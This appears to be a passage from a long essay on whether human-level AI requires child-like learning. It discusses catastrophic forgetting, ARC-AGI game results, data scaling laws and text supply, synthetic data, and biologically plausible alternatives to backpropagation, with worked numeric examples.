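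The obvious remedy is to keep training the weights on new experience, but neural networks are prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old. Two weights are enough to show this. Suppose a network multiplies its two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂, which both start at 0, and adds the results. In task A the inputs are 1 and 1, and the correct output is 1. In task B the inputs are 1 and 0, and the correct output is 0.

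| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Answer on A (should be 1) | Answer on B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B mixed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Gradient descent on task A raises both weights equally. Task B then pushes w₁ down to 0, because nothing in task B indicates that task A depended on it. The mixed training shows that the network had room for both tasks, so the forgetting came from learning them one after the other.

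Engineers can mix old examples in with the new ones, but they have to store the examples and pay to repeat them. They can also penalise changes to the weights that mattered before. A method called elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, reduces

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ measures how much the old task depended on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty protects old skills but impairs new ones somewhat. In the example above, it would stop w₁ somewhere between 0.5 and 0 and leave both answers partly wrong, because it keeps weights near their old values and does not guide them to new values that suit both tasks.

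The brain appears to solve the problem with two memory systems. According to a theory that James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995, the hippocampus stores individual events quickly, and the cortex learns slowly from many events at once. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays recent experience so that the cortex can mix it with what it already knows. Henry Molaison, a patient who lost most of his hippocampus to surgery in 1953, kept many of his older memories but could hardly form new ones of facts or events. He could still learn skills such as tracing a shape in a mirror, and he improved from day to day without remembering that he had practised.

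Human memory also has limits. Children can apparently lose even their first language once nobody speaks it to them. Koreans adopted by French families as children could not, as adults, tell Korean sentences from sentences in other unfamiliar languages.

A language model has rough counterparts to both memories, in its context window and its weights, but ordinarily no process that moves information from one to the other. Its ability to learn quickly from the context also depends on a lot of slow learning. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on BabyLM's budget could not reliably learn a task from examples in the context, and they cite earlier work which found that the circuits for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, even the lower figure is nearly 19 times the 100 million words a child encounters.

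In 2026, the Qiushi Engine work reported a small advance in lasting learning. The system continued to train an existing model on exercises that required it to use more distant context, while penalising changes to its predictions on ordinary text. For both models it trained, this method worked better overall than ordinary further training from the same starting point. It improved only slightly on the system's previous best model, from 42.02 to 42.25. Yang and colleagues also found that tests can miss forgetting if they use only familiar items. In controlled tasks, a model sometimes regained its score on those items but could no longer apply the same method to new ones.

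Developers of the largest models have so far made much of their progress by improving the notes instead. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games when it could carry forward only notes it had written for itself, and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The model was the same in both cases, which suggests that performance depends heavily on memory outside the weights. Although a game is far shorter than a career, the result also supports the suspicion that good notes could replace lasting learning on some tasks.

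### Who chooses the experience

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks the largest difference is that children actively gather their own data. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) makes this case partly through the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers promise to make soup from a stone and villagers add the carrots, onions and meat that make it delicious. Gopnik has used the tale to argue that much of the intelligence people see in a language model came from the people who wrote its training text, rated its answers and worded its prompts. She classes such models with writing and libraries, as technologies that pass on what people have already found out.

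Children run something like experiments. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-old babies a toy car that seemed to pass through a solid wall or float in mid-air. Babies who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it on a surface, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. Gopnik and her colleagues asked children and adults to work out which blocks made a machine light up. When the machine needed a combination of blocks, four- and five-year-olds realised this faster than adults, apparently because adults assumed that a single block would do.

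Children are also selective about whom they copy. In another of Gopnik's studies, an adult performed a series of actions on a toy, but only some were needed to make it play music. When she presented herself as a teacher, preschool children tended to copy everything. When she said she didn't know how the toy worked, they were more likely to leave out the useless steps. They treated the same actions as different evidence depending on what they thought she knew.

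A model in pretraining does none of this, since developers decide what it reads and in what order. A learner's own state may be a better guide to that order than a teacher's plan. BabyLM entrants have often tried ordering text from simple to complex, as a school would, with no consistent benefit. Bazin and colleagues report larger effects from methods that order text by how each piece affects the model's predictions. In reinforcement learning, a model chooses its actions and therefore some of its data, but developers still choose the tasks.

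### Learning a new game

Researchers can now measure whether models can explore. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019, test how well a system learns tasks it has never seen. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, and that each task in the second was solved by at least two members of the public.

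The third version, from 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on the number of actions, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains the rule:

score for a level = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system took. If a typical person needs 40 actions and a system needs 80, it gets 25%. Blind trial and error therefore earns very little.

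To set the baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation paid 458 people in San Francisco to play each game once. It describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people beat each one. But ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten people who played the easiest game beat it, but only 2 of 14 beat one of the hardest. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it.

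In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* tracks what happened next:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the games |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on each game in its own shorthand, recording where objects were and what moved them. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but it acknowledges that Astra has surpassed people by this measure.

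Other models still lag. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first version's puzzles in October but only 5.81% on the games, so a model that can find rules in supplied examples may still be poor at finding the examples itself. Some of the rise may also reflect familiarity with the format, since developers could practise on the public games, though the scored games are different. The foundation does not regard the result as AGI because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings.

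### Whether models generalise worse than people

These results bear on Ilya Sutskever's claim, made to Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a less successful career than a friend who practises for 100 hours and has a better feel for the subject. He also described a model that fixes one bug, introduces a second, and brings back the first when asked to fix the second. By contrast, he said, a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours.

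Sutskever accepts the objection that the teenager has had sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving, and that evolution prepared people for both. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have helped much. He infers that people have a better learning algorithm.

The inference is reasonable, but the comparison conflates how much experience a learner needs over its whole life with how much it needs for the next task. The evidence on lifetime experience supports Sutskever, since models trained on about as many words as a child encounters still fall short of five-year-olds, and more childlike data has not closed the gap. On new tasks, however, a model could by September 2026 work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models generalise dramatically worse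 than people, at least when the rules are fixed and the feedback is quick.

The four academics who argued that a chess master who learned slowly plays as well as one who learned fast would add that the amount of training over a system's lifetime is irrelevant once it has the ability. That answers the objection only for abilities a system already has when its developers release it. A new employee spends months learning things nobody has written down, such as which customers pay late and which manager to avoid, and keeps that knowledge for years. The games last minutes, so they don't test whether a model could learn over months and retain what it learned.

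## The argument from the unreasonable effectiveness of data

A slow learner can become as capable as a quick one if it gets enough examples. The best-known defence of relying on this is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira. They adapted the title from the physicist Eugene Wigner's 1960 essay on why simple mathematics explains so much of nature. Formulas as short as f = ma work well in physics, but the researchers doubted that anything so simple would ever work for language, since even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They thought their colleagues should accept the complexity and make better use of data.

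"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" centrally claims that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" that have less to learn from. It compares the Brown Corpus, a collection of a million English words with carefully corrected grammatical labels, with the trillion words of web text from which Google released word counts in 2006. The web text was unlabelled and full of spelling mistakes, but the paper argues that being a million times larger outweighed these faults. Writing knowledge down by hand was also very expensive, and one project that encoded part of a chemistry textbook for a reasoning program had cost $10,000 per page.

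### The early experiments

Some years earlier, two Microsoft researchers, Banko and Brill (2001), wanted a better grammar checker and had to decide whether to improve their learning methods or give the existing ones more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, they tried more text first. The task was to fill a gap in a sentence by choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Edited prose nearly always has the right word, so nobody had to label the answers by hand.

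Banko and Brill trained four methods to fill a gap in a sentence with the right word from a set of easily confused words. They used up to a billion words of training text, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem, and tested the methods on a million words from the Wall Street Journal. The simplest method looked only at the words immediately before and after the gap. Average accuracy across ten sets of confusable words rose by roughly the same amount each time the training text grew tenfold, and no method had levelled off at a billion words. For "among" and "between", accuracy rose from 81.8% with a million words to 90.2% with a billion. Letting three of the methods vote helped when text was scarce, but it gained little beyond a million words and lowered accuracy on the largest training sets.

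Machine translation gave a similar result with far more text. A translation program needs to know which word sequences are likely in the target language, and it can estimate this by counting. The difficulty is what to do with a sequence it has never seen. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, used a rule so crude that they named it Stupid Backoff:

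S(word | context) = count(context + word) / count(context), if the program has seen the sequence

S(word | context) = 0.4 × S(word | context without its first word), if it hasn't

Suppose the program has never seen "lukewarm cup of tea", but "tea" follows "cup of" a quarter of the time. The score for "tea" is then 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. These scores don't add up to 1, as probabilities should. Kneser-Ney smoothing produces proper probabilities but takes more computation. Brants and colleagues trained on up to 2 trillion tokens and stored up to 300 billion sequences. They found that the crude rule approached the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the amount of text grew.

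Hays and Efros (2007), in *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs*, applied the idea to pictures. Their program fills a hole in a photograph, such as one left by cutting out a car, by searching a collection for similar scenes and copying in a piece of one. According to Halevy and colleagues, the algorithm performed poorly with thousands of photographs but quite well with millions. Hays and Efros explain that the number of possible images is effectively infinite, but the number of scenes that differ in meaning is much smaller. The program needs no labels or concept of a car, but a person chooses from the several results it offers, so some of the judgement remains human.

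These experiments show that data can replace expert design on particular tasks, but not how much data a broader ability would take or whether the gains would continue.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data, made such questions easier to answer. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential ones in 2020. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

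L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and B/Dᵇ the extra loss from limited data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term is

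410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.16

and for 14 trillion it is about 0.09. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies this term by 10^−0.28, or about 0.52, so the gains shrink steadily but never stop. For a model with 70 billion weights, the increase to 14 trillion tokens would lower the total loss from about 1.94 to 1.86. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) would rise from 14.4% to 15.6%.

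Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many weights but learned from less than a quarter as much data, and took about the same computing power to train. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Kaplan's group had recommended using most of any extra computing power for a larger model, whereas the new results supported increasing size and data in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per weight.

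The published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the match worse. The new constants change the data term considerably:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
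|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Data term at 14 trillion tokens | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| Data term at 300 trillion tokens | 0.036 | 0.011 |

With the corrected constants, a shortage of data accounts for less of the loss, and adding data reduces that part faster. The corrected formula still supports the advice to use about 20 tokens per weight, which matches Chinchilla's own design. The original formula implied about 70.

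*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that this formula fits the original runs well, but that its predictions get worse as the predicted runs get larger than those used to fit it. The table's figures for 300 trillion tokens are therefore only rough estimates.

Developers now mostly use more data than the 20-to-1 rule suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. DeepSeek trained the smaller of its two V4 models, which has 284 billion weights, on 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is about 113 tokens per weight, although the model uses only 13 billion of its weights for any one token.

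### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton drew a broader conclusion in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but in the long run more general methods, mainly search and learning, did better because they could use growing computing power. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that many people in AI had accepted the lesson by around 2020, and he applies it to hand-crafted details, including those copied from the brain.

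Sutton's lesson is mainly about computing power, whereas the 2009 argument is about data. AlphaZero is a good example of Sutton's lesson but not of the 2009 argument, because it needed no human games. In a 2025 conversation with Patel, Sutton doubted whether language models were a clear example of his lesson, since they depend on so much human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

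The learning method still matters under both arguments. Google's translation work in 2007 used up to 2 trillion tokens, more than Chinchilla used fifteen years later. But it relied on a table of five-word sequences, which predicted each word from only the previous four, so it couldn't have followed an argument however much text it was built from. Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. It could do this with less text because it was a better learner and had the computing power needed to train it.

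Halevy and colleagues had also warned against inventing abstract representations, which they thought were hard to learn and tended to lose information. Neural networks rely on such representations and have replaced the counting models the three defended. The surviving part of their thesis is that a general learner with a great deal of data can beat a design full of expert knowledge. The learner had to improve a lot for this to hold across many tasks, but the improvements didn't have to come from studying people.

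### The argument applied to AGI

The argument for a human-level machine goes like this:

1. Human competence leaves regularities in recorded data, such as text, computer code, pictures and sound.
2. A general learner can capture those regularities if it has enough data.
3. Enough data exists, or developers can make it.

So human-like learning is not necessary for human-level ability.

This argument is about what engineers can do in practice, and it can succeed even if the machine needs vastly more examples than a child does. But its premises have to hold for most cognitive tasks, not just those that have left good records.

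### What records leave out

Halevy and colleagues argued that translation and speech recognition had advanced so quickly because people translate documents and write captions every day, which produces many examples that pair an input with the correct output. Labelling the grammar of a sentence is simpler in some ways, but nobody does it routinely, so researchers had to pay experts to create examples. On this account, how well a machine learns a task depends partly on whether people record both the inputs and the correct outputs in the course of ordinary work.

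Much skilled work leaves a record only of its result. A published proof omits the approaches that failed, and an architect's drawings omit the other positions the architect considered for the staircase. A learner that sees only finished work may learn to recognise good work without learning how to produce it.

One reply is that predicting the result can require something like the missing thought. Suppose a web page says "10,403 = 101 × 103". Its author may have just multiplied two primes, but a model that reads from left to right has to predict the factors from their product, which is harder. Yudkowsky used this point in 2023 to argue that a perfect predictor of human text would have to be more capable than the people who wrote it. That is true of a perfect predictor, but a real one can do quite well on average while failing at the difficult tokens, so the incentive to reconstruct the reasoning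 doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do it.

Training with verifiable rewards is a better reply. The model produces its own working, so the missing thought doesn't have to be on record.

This works only when a correct answer is easy to recognise. Persuading two angry departments to share a budget leaves few records, and no program can check whether someone did it well. People mostly learn such skills by watching colleagues and trying for themselves. The premise that competence leaves enough of a record is weakest for this kind of work.

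### Chomsky and Norvig

Critics of the 2009 paper doubted that word statistics could capture what language is about. One blog post, listed in The Noisy Channel's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), was called "Strings are not Meanings". Two years later, the linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar complaint at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said that statistical researchers had adopted a strange idea of success, which was to match a mass of unanalysed data. He thought science should explain why languages have the structure they do, and that a model that predicts the next word does not explain this.

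Peter Norvig, one of the three Google researchers, replied in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He argued that accurate description has always been part of science, and that language is a product of history and biology too untidy to fit a small set of rules. He also pointed out that statistical methods had already taken over speech recognition, translation and search. Chomsky could have granted this last point, since methods that work in products need not provide the explanation he was asking for.

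This dispute about science does not affect the argument about AGI, because a machine can be human-level even if nobody learns any linguistics from it. But Chomsky also made relevant claims about what statistical models can do. In 1957 he observed that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had presumably ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model would treat both as equally remote from the language, although every speaker can tell that only one is grammatical. In 2000, Fernando Pereira tested this with a simple statistical model that sorted words into classes it had learned from newspaper text. The model assigned the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher. Chomsky's conclusion holds for a model that only counts whole sentences, but not for one that generalises between words that occur in similar places.

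In 2023, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the New York Times that models like ChatGPT learn real languages no more easily than languages that no human could learn. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this the following year by training small models on distorted versions of English, including one in which a verb's ending appeared a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more easily. These results don't show that models learn language as children do, and children still need far fewer words. But the particular limits Chomsky proposed have not held up as reasons to think statistical learning must fail.

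### Rare cases

Halevy and colleagues thought that for many tasks, a billion or so examples would cover nearly everything that matters, so a program would need no general rules. This can't be right for arithmetic, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose two eight-digit numbers to multiply, and a trillion worked examples would cover only one in 8,000 of them. To answer the rest, a learner must find a method for multiplying.

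Many tasks fall between multiplication, where one method covers every case, and scene completion, where a similar example is enough. They have a few common situations and a great many rare ones. Suppose a job involves a trillion kinds of situation, and that the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies follow roughly this pattern. Handling only the million most common kinds would cover about half of what comes up, and handling the billion most common would cover about three-quarters. Each tenfold increase adds about 8 percentage points, which resembles the steady climb that Banko and Brill found. A learner that only memorises will therefore keep meeting situations it can't handle.

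The training loss barely reflects this, because it is an average. If a kind of problem comes up once in a million tokens, and the model raises the probability of the right token there from 0.1 to 0.9, the average loss falls by about 0.000002. That change would be too small to detect with any scaling law, even though the problem might be recognising a warning sign that a doctor sees twice in a career.

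DeepSeek's results suggest how size and data interact here. Its two V4 models learned from nearly the same amount of text, 32 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 33 trillion for the larger, which has over five times as many weights. Before any further training, they scored as follows:

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects, multiple choice) | 88.7 | 90.1 |
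| SimpleQA Verified (short questions, often about obscure facts) | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (facts the model must recall without looking them up) | 33.9 | 62.6 |

The smaller model did almost as well on widely taught material but recalled far fewer rare facts, so more weights helped in a way that more text alone might not have. Engineers can add weights or let the model look up facts, and neither requires it to learn as people do.

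Rare combinations of events are harder to handle than rare facts, because nobody can look up what to do in a situation that has never occurred. The best evidence that broad training can help is GPT-6's success at unfamiliar games, which it could not have achieved by recalling their solutions. But those games gave quick and reliable feedback. A better learning method might be far more dependable in unusual situations where feedback is slow, and people who think AGI needs such a method often have these situations in mind.

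### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of public human text are usable for training, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for repeated training on the rest. They give an 80% chance that models will be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

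Such forecasts are uncertain. In 2022, the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They had assumed that good text meant books, papers and similar sources, but later work found that carefully filtered web pages could be better, which raised the estimated supply fivefold. Researchers also found that models could be trained on the same text more than once without much harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

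The 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used are about a ninth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the estimate, reports that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If computing power kept growing at that rate, and data grew with its square root as the 20-to-1 rule implies, training sets would grow from 33 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in a little under three years. Training small models for longer would use up the text sooner.

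Some text remains to be collected. Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that truncates files above a certain size. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) examined nearly eight million PDF files and found that the archive had truncated 23% of them, and that these files contained 63% of the text. The archive raised its limit in March 2025, which solves about half the problem. Long documents such as theses and technical reports may be especially useful for learning difficult work, and DeepSeek prioritised collecting them for V4.

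Counting new web pages overstates their usefulness, because people did not write all of them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share was growing faster each year.

A fixed supply of text would not stop progress at once. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers could keep training larger models on the same text, with gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power, before performance levelled off. By either set of constants, more data would reduce the loss of a model trained on 300 trillion tokens by only another 0.01 to 0.04, though nobody knows which abilities depend on that reduction.

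Developers had already begun to rely less on larger pretraining runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointment that met OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much computing power as the one before, but GPT-5, released that summer, did not.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to stretch a limited supply is to read it again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, at least for their models. After that the benefit fell away quickly, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes in its survey of the options. The original scaling law cannot represent this, because it counts every token as new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026)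 therefore separates the two quantities:

D = U × passes

where U is the number of different tokens. A trillion tokens read four times and four trillion read once give the same D, but their values of U differ by a factor of four.

In the more recent *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model could do with limited text and unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about one and a half times as many words as a child hears by age thirteen. The usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually worsens performance, because the model memorises the text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. They countered this with much stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the usual approach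 would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of these methods, even with unlimited computing power.

This averaging resembles the voting that Banko and Brill found useless on large collections of text. The two findings are compatible, since voting had also helped them when text was scarce. Together they suggest that such methods look unnecessary while data is plentiful but become valuable again when it runs short.

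If the fivefold gain held for the largest models, it would postpone the shortage by about two years at the rate of growth described above. The gain is small compared with the gap between a model and a child, which is at least a factor of thousands. Computing power can therefore replace some data, but nothing so far suggests that it could replace most data without a different kind of learner.

### Making new data

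Developers can also have models write their own training data, but rare cases can then disappear. If one sentence in a thousand mentions an unusual fact, a sample of 1,000 sentences will leave it out 37% of the time (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). A model trained only on a sample without the fact can't include it in the next model's training data. Researchers call the gradual loss of variety over several generations *model collapse*, and DeepSeek filters out mass-produced web text partly to avoid it.

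Banko and Brill encountered a related problem in 2001. They trained ten versions of a program on a million correctly labelled words, let the programs label further text, and kept only the cases on which all ten agreed. They then retrained on the original words and the cases they had kept.

| Training text | "then" or "than" | "among" or "between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with correct answers | 96.24% | 81.83% |
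| The same, plus 10 million words of program-labelled text | 96.20% | 83.35% |
| The same, plus 100 million words | 97.15% | 82.70% |
| The same, plus 500 million words | 95.88% | 82.48% |
| 1 billion words with correct answers | 98.78% | 90.21% |

The extra text raised accuracy slightly at first, then lowered it. Banko and Brill thought this was probably because the cases on which all ten programs agreed were not typical. When they kept every label regardless of agreement, accuracy with 500 million words fell to 76% for "then" and "than" and to 53% for "among" and "between".

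The ten programs lacked an outside source of correct answers, which verifiable rewards supply for some tasks. Suppose a model solves 100 out of 1,000 problems. Training on all its answers would teach it mostly mistakes. A perfect check keeps the 100 correct answers and discards the rest. If the check also passes 5% of the wrong answers, it keeps another 45, and only 69% of the selected answers are correct. A reliable check can therefore produce training data that is better than the model's average work, without anyone having to write new examples.

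In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming. Answers in these areas are the easiest to check. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek trains its model to grade answers against written criteria, with only a small number of human judgements to guide it. This method works on tasks that exact checks can't cover, but the grader may share the faults of the model it is grading.

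So there is probably enough data for work that people have documented well or that a program can check. For other work, developers still have to pay people for examples or let the system learn on the job, where needing thousands of attempts can be very costly.

### Whose regularities they are

The argument implies that a machine's learning process need not resemble a person's, but it does not extend to the behaviour the machine learns, because people produced the data. Halevy and colleagues advised researchers to trust that human languages had already developed words for the important concepts. The people who developed those words had largely decided which distinctions are worth making, and a model that learns from their text inherits those decisions.

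A model trained to predict human text also learns things nobody would choose to teach. A model that predicted children's homework perfectly would sometimes have to give 57 as the wrong answer to 90 − 47. A model that predicts arguments online has to predict insults, flattery and stubbornness, because people write them. Later training can make such behaviour less common, but the model has already learned to produce it.

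Training on text that machines generate and programs check weakens this connection. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, including one that no mathematician would find natural. As more of a model's training comes from such checks, its data will reflect less of how people do things and more of what works.

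## Evolution, brains and gradient descent as optimisers

A learning system needs a procedure for turning data into changes to billions of connections. Language models use gradient descent. In people, natural selection shaped the genome, and each brain then adjusts its own synapses (the connections between neurons) by a rule that neuroscientists have not identified. If human-level ability depended on natural selection or on the brain's learning rule, an AI that lacked that process could not make up for it with more data.

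### Backpropagation with two weights

*Backpropagation* is the method that tells gradient descent how a small increase in each weight would change the loss. Consider a network with one hidden unit, h, between its input x and its output y:

h = w₁x

y = w₂h

If x = 2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, then h is 2 and y is 6. Suppose the right answer is 4. The error e is 2, and the loss, ½e², is also 2. The slopes of the loss are

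slope for w₂ = e × h = 2 × 2 = 4

slope for w₁ = e × w₂ × x = 2 × 3 × 2 = 12

The slope for w₁ includes w₂ because a change in w₁ affects the output only through w₂. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ falls to 0.88 and w₂ to 2.96. The output becomes 5.21 and the loss drops to 0.73.

In a deep network, backpropagation starts with the error at the output and passes it back one layer at a time, multiplying by the weights it crosses. A single backward pass gives the slope of the error with respect to every weight, and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Testing each weight separately in a network with a billion weights would take a billion runs for each update.

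### Why brains probably don't use it

The correction to w₁ depends on w₂, which in a brain would be the strength of a different synapse. Neurons send signals along their output fibres in one direction, so to compute this correction a brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that always matched the forward ones.

Backpropagation also has separate phases. The network first computes its answer and stores the activity of every layer, then uses the stored values as the errors travel back. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists this among the problems with backpropagation as a model of the brain. It also notes that backpropagated errors leave the network's activity unchanged, whereas learning signals in the brain strongly influence activity.

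Another difficulty is that backpropagation requires a separate positive or negative error for each hidden unit. A synapse can plausibly respond to the activity of the two neurons it joins, and to chemicals such as dopamine that reach many synapses at once. Neither signal indicates how much one neuron contributed to a mistake many layers away.

These problems mean the brain can't run backpropagation exactly, but it could still approximate it. The same work on error neurons proposes a cortical circuit that would learn continuously, and measurements that could distinguish it from rival theories. Marblestone told Patel that nobody knows whether the cortex runs crude versions of backpropagation through a few layers or does something else entirely.

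### Feedback alignment

*Feedback alignment*, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, replaces the matching backward weights with fixed random numbers. In the example above, a backward weight of 0.5 instead of 3 would give w₁ a slope of 2 instead of 12, still with the right sign. A backward weight of −0.5 would give the slope the wrong sign, and the output would at first rise from 6 to about 6.2. But w₂ keeps falling while the output is too high, and with small enough steps the network still settles at 4. In larger networks, the forward weights tend to roughly align with the random backward ones during training, which makes the errors sent backward more useful.

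This works well on small pictures but much less well on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026). A later method, Weight Mirror, learns backward weights that match the forward ones and performs nearly as well as backpropagation on ImageNet. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) attributes the weakness of the random version to two missing local corrections rather than to a fundamental limit. The need for exactly matching connections therefore looks like the least serious of the three biological problems.

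### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

*Predictive coding* changes the order of events. Each layer's activity predicts the next layer's, and the network tries to reduce the total mismatch

E = ½ Σₖ (hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁))²

where hₖ is the activity of layer k and fₖ(hₖ₋₁) is the prediction from the layer before. During training, the correct answer sets the output. The activity in between then shifts until E is as low as it can get with the present weights. Only then do the weights change, and each change depends on the mismatch and activity at the two ends of one connection.

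Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, call this principle *prospective configuration*, because the neurons first take up the activity they should have after learning. They argue that the brain learns this way, and that this way of learning is better for an animal than backpropagation. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but still expect the salmon.

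Suppose one hidden unit links the sight of the river to both expectations, and that the input and all three weights are 1. Backpropagation weakens the connection to the sound, but also the shared connection into the hidden unit, so the bear expects less salmon too. In predictive coding, the hidden unit first settles at ⅔, midway between the demands of the sight (1), the silence (0) and the smell (1). That is too low to predict the smell fully, so learning strengthens the connection to the smell and makes up for most of the damage. With step sizes that correct the sound by the same amount, the results are:

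| | Expected sound (should be 0) | Expected smell (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one step of predictive coding | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Song and colleagues report that test error in a 15-layer network fell faster with prospective configuration than with backpropagation, and that the advantage grew with depth. Prospective configuration also learned better when the weights had to change after every single experience, as they must in an animal, and it reproduced results from several experiments on people and rats. The theory still has a biological problem, because in its standard version the hidden unit has to receive the output mismatches multiplied by the forward weights, which would require matching connections in the brain.

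### How well the substitutes scale

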